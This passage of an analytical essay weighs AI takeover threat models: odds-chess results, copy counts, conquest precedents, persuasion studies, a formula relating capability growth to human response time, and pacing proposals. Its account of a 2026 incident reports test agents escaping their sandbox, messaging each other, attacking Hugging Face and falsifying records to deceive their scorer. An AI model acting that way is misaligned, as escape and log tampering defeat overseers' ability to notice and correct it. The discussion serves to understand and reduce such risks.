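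In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara beat the ordinary Leela Chess Zero engine 7–3 when it played without a knight, according to the Vietnamese news report *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. The engine was already far stronger than any human, but it lacked practice at playing from behind. Its developers then trained a version specifically for playing with a piece missing. That version won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, according to Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024). *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* (Kaufman, 2025) describes it overwhelming players with both its knights removed, although the developers had originally expected it to be an even match for them with one removed.

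Later results come from VnExpress, Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, and two of the project's own reports, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). In blitz, each player has only a few minutes for the whole game.

| Leela plays without | Pace | Opponent | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players | Won 14–2 |
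| A knight | 60 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old former US champion | Lost 3.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 17 strong players, nine of them with master titles | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| A queen, in return for the opponent's knight | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong, a top grandmaster | Lost 14–20 |

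Xiong was the only player to win the last challenge, which offered a $300 prize. Four other grandmasters and several international masters, who hold the title just below grandmaster, tried the same version and failed.

People do much better against Leela when they have more time. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these games on his home computers, estimates that a player rated about 2,400 is an even match for Leela playing without a rook if the human has 90 minutes. In blitz, Leela performed at about 2,900 with the same handicap. Part of what looks like better judgement is therefore speed, and people can reduce that advantage by slowing the game down.

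Leela usually wins these games by keeping the position complicated and waiting for mistakes, rather than with one brilliant move. In Jerusalem, when Leela started without a rook, only players who scored at least 97 percent for accuracy, as graded by another engine, beat it, and some lost with over 90 percent. A side with a large lead can lose it through ordinary human error if the contest lasts long enough. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* cautions that statistics from casual online games are probably biased in Leela's favour, so the matches and prize events are better evidence.

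These handicaps are smaller than they look. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, a full army apart from the king is worth 39 points. Playing without a knight gives up 8 percent of that, and swapping a queen for a knight gives up about 15 percent, so Leela still has most of its army. With only a king it couldn't beat a beginner, because a lone king can't checkmate anyone. The results therefore show that great skill can make up for a moderate shortage of resources, but not that it can make up for having almost none.

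A human playing chess also has to keep playing by fixed rules. In the real world, people might change the rules or cut off the machine's electricity, but an AI might find moves that nobody knew were possible.

### How many copies there could be

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy argues that AI wouldn't need to be cleverer than people to overpower them. He estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use as much computing power as the training took to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

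If training takes about 10^30 operations and running one copy at human speed takes about 10^14 operations a second, the computation used for training could run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 320 million years of work. That would be roughly a year of work by a tenth of the world's workforce.

Both inputs are uncertain, and the result is very sensitive to them. Public estimates for the largest training runs so far are closer to 10^27 operations than to 10^30. If a run of that size produced a human-level AI, the number of copies would be a thousand times smaller:

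| Operations to train | Operations per second to run one copy | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 320 million |
| 10^27 | 10^14 | 320,000 |
| 10^27 | 10^16, a high estimate for the brain | 3,200 |
| 10^27 | 2 × 10^12, a language model writing steadily | 16 million |

The bottom row assumes a model that uses 100 billion of its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) for each fragment of a word and writes ten fragments a second. Each parameter requires about two operations per fragment. If the model needed to think through a hundred fragments for every one it put to use, the figure would fall to 160,000. Developers can also use more chips to run a model than to train it, so none of these figures is an upper limit.

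People would still far outnumber even 16 million copies. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on the copies working together better than people do, on having somewhere to work without interference, and on people not having comparable AI on their side. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that the copies would automatically work together. Developers adapt models for different uses, so AI systems will probably differ, and even exact copies might each care about their own interests. He also thinks AI systems will get better at coordinating gradually, which would give people time to notice.

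Copies of one model start with an advantage in coordinating, because they had the same training and tend to react to the same situation in similar ways. Whether this similarity amounts to a common aim matters more than whether there are 300,000 copies or 300 million, and developers could test for it.

### Small forces that conquered empires

A few times in history, a small group has overpowered an enormous one. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three cases. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with around 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200. Afonso de Albuquerque, operating far from home, seized some of the main ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1507 and 1515.

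Kokotajlo notes that all this happened before the Industrial Revolution, when Europe's technological lead was fairly modest. The invaders also knew little about the places they attacked and often quarrelled among themselves. He concludes that a small AI project or system taking over much of the world is less implausible than people tend to think.

Years earlier, commenters on *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage, had raised two objections to the Spanish cases. First, far more than a few hundred people fought on the Spanish side. Local rebels joined in large numbers, wrongly expecting to be in a good position afterwards. Second, diseases to which the Spaniards were largely immune did much of the damage.

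Kokotajlo replied in the same discussion that an AI could have local help too, and that a takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. This is a reasonable answer, but it changes what the cases are evidence for. With 500 men, Cortés led one part of a divided population against another rather than overpowering a united people, so his advantage lay as much in diplomacy as in steel and horses. An AI in his position would need cooperation from people who could refuse.

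Albuquerque is the better case against the objection about disease, since people around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same illnesses as Europeans. But he conquered much less, so his case is also the least like a takeover of the world. The Portuguese controlled ports and sea routes but did not conquer the great inland states, and Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513.

All three cases are also famous because they succeeded. An accurate success rate would have to include failures like the expedition of Pánfilo de Narváez, who landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men and a similar advantage in weapons. Only four of those who marched inland survived.

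### What a small advantage is worth

The conquests suggest that a small overall advantage can be decisive if it is large where the opponent is most vulnerable. The Inca state depended heavily on its emperor, so capturing him helped the Spanish more than winning several battles would have.

A small advantage can also add up over many contests. Suppose an AI and a group of people divide 100 units of resources between them and play for one unit at a time until one side has everything. This is a standard problem in probability, known as the gambler's ruin. If the AI wins each round with probability p, loses with probability q = 1 − p, and starts with n units, its chance of ending up with everything is

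(1 − (q/p)^n) / (1 − (q/p)^100)

When p is exactly one half, the chance is simply n/100.

| AI's chance of winning a round | Starting with 1 unit | Starting with 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 10% |
| 52% | 8% | 55% |
| 60% | 33% | 98% |

An edge of two percentage points helps an AI little if it starts with 1 percent of the resources, because a short run of bad luck usually eliminates it. With 10 percent, the same edge makes it the favourite to win. Whatever gives an AI a modest share of the resources at the start may therefore matter more than making it somewhat cleverer.

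The model assumes that people keep playing for the same stakes however much they lose. Human control is largely the ability to stop the game, so the model applies best where people don't notice that they are losing or can't agree to stop. The model also assumes that people don't learn, though grandmasters have had two years of practice against Leela and the engine has improved faster than they have.

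### Whether capability turns into power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the debate focuses too much on capability and too little on power. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better technology and institutions. AI is part of that technology, so people can use it to become more powerful. They can also decide what an AI can access.

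In Grace's reading group, Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to compete with the rest of the world. Even then, it would produce the equivalent of $10 trillion a year, compared with about $80 trillion for the world economy at the time of his estimate. With a thousandfold gain, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought governments were much more likely to seize such a firm's assets than the firm was to seize theirs.

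A reader objected that the team would have to match only the parts of the economy that decide a conflict. Christiano allowed for a similar possibility, that a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world. He considered this unlikely unless the change was fast and unexpected. His figures also depend on the starting budget, since a company that spends $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same $10 trillion.

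### Persuasion

Persuasion is one of the few ways intelligence might lead to power without money or machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests.

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares leading AI models with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Participants weren't told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

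| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They were also coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place, but the coaching didn't make them significantly more persuasive. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably better than the AI.

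The AI's advantage came mainly from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted how persuasive someone was, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

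In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person on average, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people may trust a friend or a doctor more than an AI.

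These results are evidence that AI can be better than experts at changing minds, but they don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Giving away part of a £1 bonus barely goes against a person's interests, and persuading someone to hand over a password or vote away their own authority would be much harder. A member of a real group can also ask a colleague before acting on what a stranger said.

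The number of conversations an AI can hold matters more than the size of the effect. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. An AI running 10,000 copies can hold that many in a quarter of an hour, and can talk to the same people again the next day. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading.

### Whether an AI would fight

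Barnett thinks a violent takeover is unlikely even if AI systems become much more capable than people. He expects many AI systems with comparable power, which would block one another. Wealth, military strength and company revenue are all unequally distributed, but a single person, country or firm rarely holds more than 80 percent of the total. A large lead for one AI project would weaken this argument. A critic suggested comparing biological species instead, and among large animals one species holds nearly all the power. The conclusion depends largely on which comparison is right, and that isn't obvious.

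He also argues that an AI would rarely benefit from fighting. War destroys resources and the AI might lose, so it could do better by trading and getting rich within the law. If people were too weak to resist it, it would also have little to gain by defeating them.

An AI could gain more from either fighting or trading. Suppose an attempted takeover has a 30 percent chance of success and would destroy half of the world's resources. On average, it would leave the AI with 15 percent of present resources. An AI that expects to get 20 percent by trading would do better to keep the peace, and one that expects 5 percent would do better to fight, unless it strongly dislikes risk. Barnett therefore recommends giving AI systems legal rights, so that they have less reason to revolt. His critics reply that an AI might have to use a temporary advantage before people catch up, and that people who can build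 rival AI systems remain a threat even if they are otherwise weak. Barnett estimated the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at about 10 percent, which is low compared with other estimates in this debate, but not low in itself.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would be so far ahead that people would simply lose, rather than fight a costly war against a comparable power. They don't claim to know how it would win. A weak chess player can't predict which moves a strong engine will make, but can predict that it will win. People also understand the real world less completely than the rules of chess, which leaves more room for moves they haven't thought of.

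This is a good reply to anyone who feels safe because they can't think of a way for an AI to win. But we can reliably predict that a chess engine will win because both sides start with the same pieces and people have watched engines win many thousands of games. There is no such record for contests between an AI and a society. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires the AI's lead to be large enough to make up for starting with very little. Whether it would be depends on how high the ceiling on AI ability is and how quickly an AI could turn ideas into resources. If people already depend on AI for much of their work, it could succeed with a much smaller lead.

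## How fast growth must be to outrun human correction

Even people with the power to stop an AI have to notice a problem, decide what to do and act in time. Their response time runs from the first sign of the problem to a correction that works. Growth that is harmless when people can respond within a week may be far too fast when they need three years.

A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, connects the two speeds. Suppose capability can grow by a factor M between the first reliable warning and the point where correction fails. If the doubling time is constant, that growth takes log2(M) doublings, so people keep control only if

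doubling time > response time / log2(M)

If M is 4, the AI can double its capability twice after the warning before it is too late. People who need 12 months to respond then keep control only if the doubling time is longer than six months. The table gives the doubling time that growth must stay above in some other cases:

| Room for growth after the warning (M) | Response takes 1 month | Response takes 12 months | Response takes 3 years |
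|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.7 months | 21 months | 5.1 years |
| 2 | 1 month | 12 months | 3 years |
| 4 | 2 weeks | 6 months | 18 months |
| 16 | 1 week | 3 months | 9 months |

Cutting the response time from 12 months to 6 helps as much as raising M from 4 to 16. That is encouraging, because people can practise responding faster, while nobody knows how large M is.

If people never respond, growth at any rate eventually outruns correction, unless the AI reaches a ceiling first. An AI that doubles its capability once a decade uses up a fourfold margin in 20 years. People may well fail to respond to growth that slow, since each year's change looks harmless. The formula also breaks down when M is 1, because log2(1) is zero. In that case the first reliable warning comes when correction has already failed, so even an instant response is too late. A system that hides what it is doing pushes M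 towards 1.

Growth that speeds up leaves less time than the formula gives. Suppose M is 4, the current doubling time is seven months, and people need 12 months to make a correction. The formula gives them 14 months, but if the second doubling takes 30 percent less time than the first, they have only 11.9 months, and the correction comes slightly too late.

Growth in large steps is also a problem. Suppose one lab builds a system twice as capable as the last every six months, and another builds one 16 times as capable every two years. Capability doubles every six months on average at both labs. With M at 4, the first lab will at some point have a system that has given a warning and that people can still correct. The second lab can go straight from a system that gives no warning to one that nobody can correct. Ord similarly worries that self-improvement would lead to larger jumps between releases,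 which would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A real case shows how long people can take to notice a problem, decide what to do and act. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a report on the incident on 26 August. The dates below come from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

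| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent leaves the earliest relevant trace in an internal OpenAI service |
| 13 May | Agents start using the service to leave each other messages |
| By 26 May | Agents have reached the public internet; a team at OpenAI sees the messages and disallows internet access that month |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags the agents' activity, but OpenAI lets the run continue |
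| 4 July | The internal service fails and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face, with the peak from 11 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents did it |
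| 21 July | OpenAI takes responsibility in public |

OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the attack to find out that its own agents were behind it. It took 23 days counting from the alert on 27 June, and 73 days counting from the first trace in May. The response time therefore depends a good deal on what counts as the first sign of a problem. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

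Much of this delay came after OpenAI had detected part of the problem. A team saw the messages in May, and a tool flagged the activity in June, but neither led to a lasting correction. OpenAI's new rules seem meant to address this. Staff are to get an alert within 30 minutes of a problem being detected, and the work pauses automatically if the problem stays unresolved. The automatic pause is probably the more important change, since an alert alone did not stop the run in June.

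The agents also made themselves harder to investigate by tampering with the records of their own actions. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found this when they studied the attack at OpenAI's request. The agents were trying to deceive the program that scored their test, but false records can mislead a human investigator just as well.

Growth in capability doesn't explain the failure. If capability doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace of METR's time horizon, it grows only about 1.5-fold in 73 days. The agents could already do the damage, and they did it in less than a week. The formula covers only how fast an AI's capability grows, so it leaves out the danger of an already capable AI acting quickly.

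The incident may still have been a warning in the formula's sense. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Some less severe incidents happened at his own company. At one doubling every four months, six to 12 months means growth by a factor of about 3 to 8. If damage on that scale is where correction starts to fail, M would be in that range. Amodei doesn't explain how he arrived at six to 12 months, so this is a rough guess at best.

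### Laws and other slow responses

A company can shut down a test in minutes once it decides to, but a legislature usually needs years to act. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, about 80 months after the proposal. With M at 4, a response that slow would work only if the doubling time were longer than 40 months. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow about a millionfold before the duties applied.

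This comparison is somewhat unfair to laws, because nobody proposed the AI Act as an emergency measure and a legislature can do much of its work before any warning. If a law has already given a regulator the power to stop a training run, responding to a new danger takes only as long as the regulator needs to decide. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree, but even a very slow institution can be useful if it starts early enough.

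Faster technology doesn't make people respond faster. Forethought asks what would have happened if the century after 1925 had gone ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. If people also thought ten times as fast, the same events would just take less time. Since they can't, it would be like living through the original events while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

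AI advisers could shorten some of these delays, for instance by summarising evidence or drafting options. Forethought expects them to help significantly, but thinks the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions would still limit good decisions. Letting an AI make the decision would be faster, but people would then need some way to notice and correct its mistakes.

### Checking work that nobody understands

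Self-improvement can also make problems harder to notice, because there is more work to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in the amount of code the company's engineers write. If an engineer used to spend an hour a day reading her colleagues' code, reading eight times as much with the same care would take her whole working day. If she still spends one hour and reads at the same pace, she reads an eighth of the code and has a seven in eight chance of missing an error that appears in only one place.

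Checking the AI's work may also become too difficult for a human engineer, however much time she has. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* reports that Anthropic expects fully self-improving AI to push human engineers into oversight and verification. But people usually learn to judge research by doing it. An engineer who only checks an AI's work may slowly lose the skill she needs to check it usefully, and a new employee may never acquire that skill.

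She could have another AI explain the code or look for errors, which would probably catch many ordinary mistakes but help less with those that both systems tend to make. A lab could measure how much its reviewers still understand by planting known errors in the AI's work and counting how many they find. If they found 80 percent last year and 40 percent this year, the reviews would be half as effective, even if they all finished on schedule. The response time is infinite for a problem that the reviewers can't recognise at all.

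### Flaws that pass from one generation to the next

If each AI helps build the next one, a flaw in its aims can end up in its successors. Suppose each generation has a 0.99 probability of keeping the aims people intended. The probability that 50 successive generations all keep them is 0.99^50, or about 0.61, so the intended aims would be lost about two times in five.

This calculation assumes that every generation runs the same 1 percent risk, whatever happened to the earlier ones. But a lab probably trains successive models in similar ways, so they may tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 1 percent chance that the training method spoils every generation and a 99 percent chance that it never spoils any. The whole series of 50 then has a 99 percent chance of being safe, the same as each generation. One clear success would then prove that the method works, whereas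 if the risks were independent, the next generation would still run a 1 percent risk.

The risk could also change from one generation to the next. Suppose it is 0.1 percent for the first generation and rises by 0.1 percentage points each time, perhaps because the systems get harder to check. It reaches 5 percent for the fiftieth generation, and the chance that all 50 keep the intended aims is about 27 percent. If the risk instead starts at 1 percent and halves with every generation, the chance is about 98 percent. Anthropic thinks the risk could move in either direction. A well-aligned model (one with the aims people intended) might find new ways to keep its successors safe, or misalignment might compound over the generations. Anthropic says it is least sure about this part of the future.

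If people catch and repair nine out of ten flawed generations before they build the next one, the risk of a lasting flaw falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per generation, and the chance that the whole series avoids one rises to about 95 percent. Correction is harder in a case Ord mentions, where a single unaligned AI deliberately corrupts all the systems that come after it. Such an AI would presumably try to hide the flaw, so people would be least likely to catch the most serious failures.

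The calculation therefore mainly shows that safety tests on a single model can't establish that a long series of models will be safe, and its figure of 0.61 is not a forecast. Beyond those tests, a lab would need to know whether the risk per generation is rising and how often its checks catch a flaw that someone has tried to hide.

### Proposals for a faster response

In the formula, halving the response time helps exactly as much as doubling the doubling time, so people can work on either. They can respond faster if they get better information sooner. It would help if leading labs reported their generation times, as Ord suggests, particularly for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it. A lab that takes a small step every six months can have the same doubling time as one that takes a huge step every two years.

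Amodei also wants every leading lab to host embedded evaluators, who are outside experts from an organisation such as METR with much the same access as an employee. They would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

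Evaluators might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff saw some of the signs but didn't realise how serious they were, and an outsider might have made the same mistake. But an outsider would have had less reason to let the run continue, and could have told others about it before the attack.

Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR. In December, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the evaluators but complained that the labs were not giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators can't help a lab notice a problem sooner if they can't see the part of the lab where it begins.

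### Proposals for slower growth

People in this debate call deliberately slower development "pacing". An open letter from July 2026 was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei's September essay links to it. According to *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, on the economics blog Noahpinion, the biggest open question is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

Amodei proposed a waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for work on safety, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

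If each model has to wait before it can help build its successor, the wait sets a minimum time between generations. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days allows at most four to six. Fifty generations would take about two years with the 14-day wait and more than 12 years with the 90-day wait. Training also takes time, so the actual pace would be slower.

The minimum wait between generations doesn't limit how much each generation adds, though. With a 90-day wait, capability can double every three months if each generation brings a twofold gain, or every six and a half weeks if the gain is fourfold. A lab could also keep using its older models during the wait, so human researchers wouldn't be working alone.

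In November, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If that is right, a complete ban on such help today would, by a rough estimate, almost double the doubling time, which would help nearly as much as halving the response time. A waiting period would achieve less, but its effect would grow if the self-improvement loop became stronger, which is also when people would need it most.

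Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the meantime, it moved staff to security and monitoring, and says it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The delay gives people extra time only once, whereas slower growth gives them extra time with every doubling. Six weeks can still matter if people use them to make later responses faster, for example by installing better monitoring.

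Amodei's proposal for thresholds comes closest to the condition in the formula. Regulators would block a lab from training or deploying a model above a certain level of capability unless its safety measures had improved to match. Growth would then pause until the response was in place, however long that took. But he hasn't proposed values for the thresholds, and regulators would need a reliable way to measure both capability and safety.

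### Objections to slowing down

When others proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody would know what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to show the problems that researchers wanted to study. He now thinks that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. This change is reasonable because the Hugging Face incident gave researchers real misbehaviour to analyse. But his figure of a year or two is a judgement rather than a calculation, and the benefit depends on labs spending the time on safety.

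Other critics doubt Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing down, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine. A selfish motive wouldn't make slower growth less useful, but it is a good reason not to rely on voluntary measures, which a company can drop when they become expensive. Amodei calls Anthropic's measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, and he also thinks self-regulation is not enough.

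Even compulsory rules may be easy to get around. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of labs' risk reports but expects that a lab could satisfy the law with a report that reveals little. In his view, Anthropic has already written one safety framework for a California law and another that it actually follows. Musk raised a different problem when he said that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public but that research itself was unlikely to slow down. If a lab delays only the release, it can still use the new model to help build the next one, so the self-improvement loop runs as fast as before.

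Some politicians think slowing down is too weak a response. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable. He wants the benefits of AI, believes careful developers can build it safely, and fears authoritarian states would build it first. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be safe or says whether he would want a pause that included every country. The formula gives some support to a ban if people have no workable response, because slower growth would then only postpone the loss of control. A ban would act as a ceiling if governments could enforce it.

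The most politically influential objection to a slowdown is that rivals would not slow down. According to Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei shares part of this worry. He wants to combine a slowdown with limits on China's access to advanced chips, so that China can't overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The two governments have at least agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which could help each notice a problem sooner without slowing anyone down.

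Anthropic has said that a pause would need all the leading labs to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed. The growth rate that matters for human control is that of the most capable AI, whoever builds it. A company that slows down alone reduces that rate only if it is ahead, and only until another company catches up.

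## Sudden or gradual takeoff, and who gets ahead

How soon another company catches up with the leader depends on whether AI progress is gradual or sudden. If progress comes in small steps that everyone can see and copy, the runner-up is rarely far behind, but a lab that can take a huge step on its own may have no serious rival for a while. People have argued since at least 2008 about which to expect.

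### Yudkowsky against Hanson

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the question on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single project could build an AI that improved itself past the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected the gains to spread across the whole economy.

Hanson also thought change could be fast. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every thousand years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. If the pattern held, the economy might double within weeks or months in a fourth stage. But he thought each transition had given early adopters a smaller edge over everyone else than the last, because people had become better at trading and at copying each other. So the two mainly disagreed about where the growth would happen.

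Hanson also doubted that intelligence depends on a few big insights that one team could find and keep. He thought most innovation consists of many small improvements by many people. His example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who planned in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 his group demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and shared editing, decades before most people had them. But the group never dominated the computer industry, and other companies turned its ideas into successful products.

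Yudkowsky replied that firms can sell each other ordinary tools, but an improvement to one AI's design may be useless to an AI with a different design, so far fewer improvements would spread between projects. He also thought a gradual takeoff would require a coincidence. If an AI's gains feed back into its ability to improve itself, growth should either fizzle out or explode, and only one rate of diminishing returns would keep it steady. He is right over an unlimited range, where steady growth requires the exponent r to be exactly 1. But exponents slightly above and below 1 give similar growth over the range that matters to people, so a fairly wide band of returns would look gradual.

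Engelbart's tools are weak evidence too, because they helped people work but people still did the work, so each gain added little to the next. Hanson's case is stronger for the period before AI does most AI research. Grace noted in her reading group that most of the improvement before Bostrom's crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leading project.

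### Christiano's slightly worse version

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives a more general reason to expect gradual progress. For most things people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to build and nearly as useful, so if many people are trying, someone will build the worse version first. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI should therefore come before one that is extremely good at it, and the mediocre one will already have sped up research and changed the economy.

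He accepted that there are exceptions, and considered nuclear weapons the best example. A kilogram of uranium holds millions of times as much energy as a kilogram of explosive. Nothing in ordinary chemistry lies between them, and a chain reaction doesn't work below a minimum size, so nobody in 1943 could have built a slightly worse atomic bomb.

So the argument depends on people already trying to build the technology, and on a slightly worse version being worth having. The first condition clearly holds for AI, on which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The second is less certain, because some AI abilities might be worthless until they are complete, like a bridge that reaches nine tenths of the way across a river.

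### The reply from human evolution

The usual counterexample is the human brain, which is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout. Yet chimpanzees live in a few African forests, while people have been to the Moon. A fairly small change in design seems to have made humans enormously more powerful.

Christiano answered that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for skill with technology, so easy improvements in reasoning could go unused for millions of years. AI companies look for such improvements all the time and would probably find them one by one.

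But a threshold can turn steady progress into a sudden change even when people are watching. Suppose each generation of a species invents one useful thing and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If it passes on half, its knowledge levels off at two inventions. At 90 percent it levels off at ten, and at 99 percent at a hundred. If nothing is lost, knowledge grows forever. If a species went from 90 to 100 percent, its individuals would change only slightly, but together they would start to build a civilisation.

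AI research may have a threshold like this. Thorstad's bottleneck limits the speed-up to tenfold if AI does 90 percent of the work instantly and to a hundredfold at 99 percent, but at 100 percent people no longer limit it. But if the human share halves every six months, the limit doubles every six months, and a lab would see plenty of acceleration before AI took over the last task. The change would be abrupt only if AI became able to do many of the remaining tasks at once, perhaps because they all depended on the same missing skill.

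Human evolution was also more gradual than the comparison with chimpanzees makes it look. Our ancestors were making stone tools more than two million years ago, and the species between us and chimpanzees have died out. Most of the growth in human power came in the last 12,000 years, when brains hardly changed. That supports Yudkowsky's worry that power can rise suddenly, but the cause was accumulated knowledge spread across millions of people, which is closer to Hanson's view.

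### What would count as a jump

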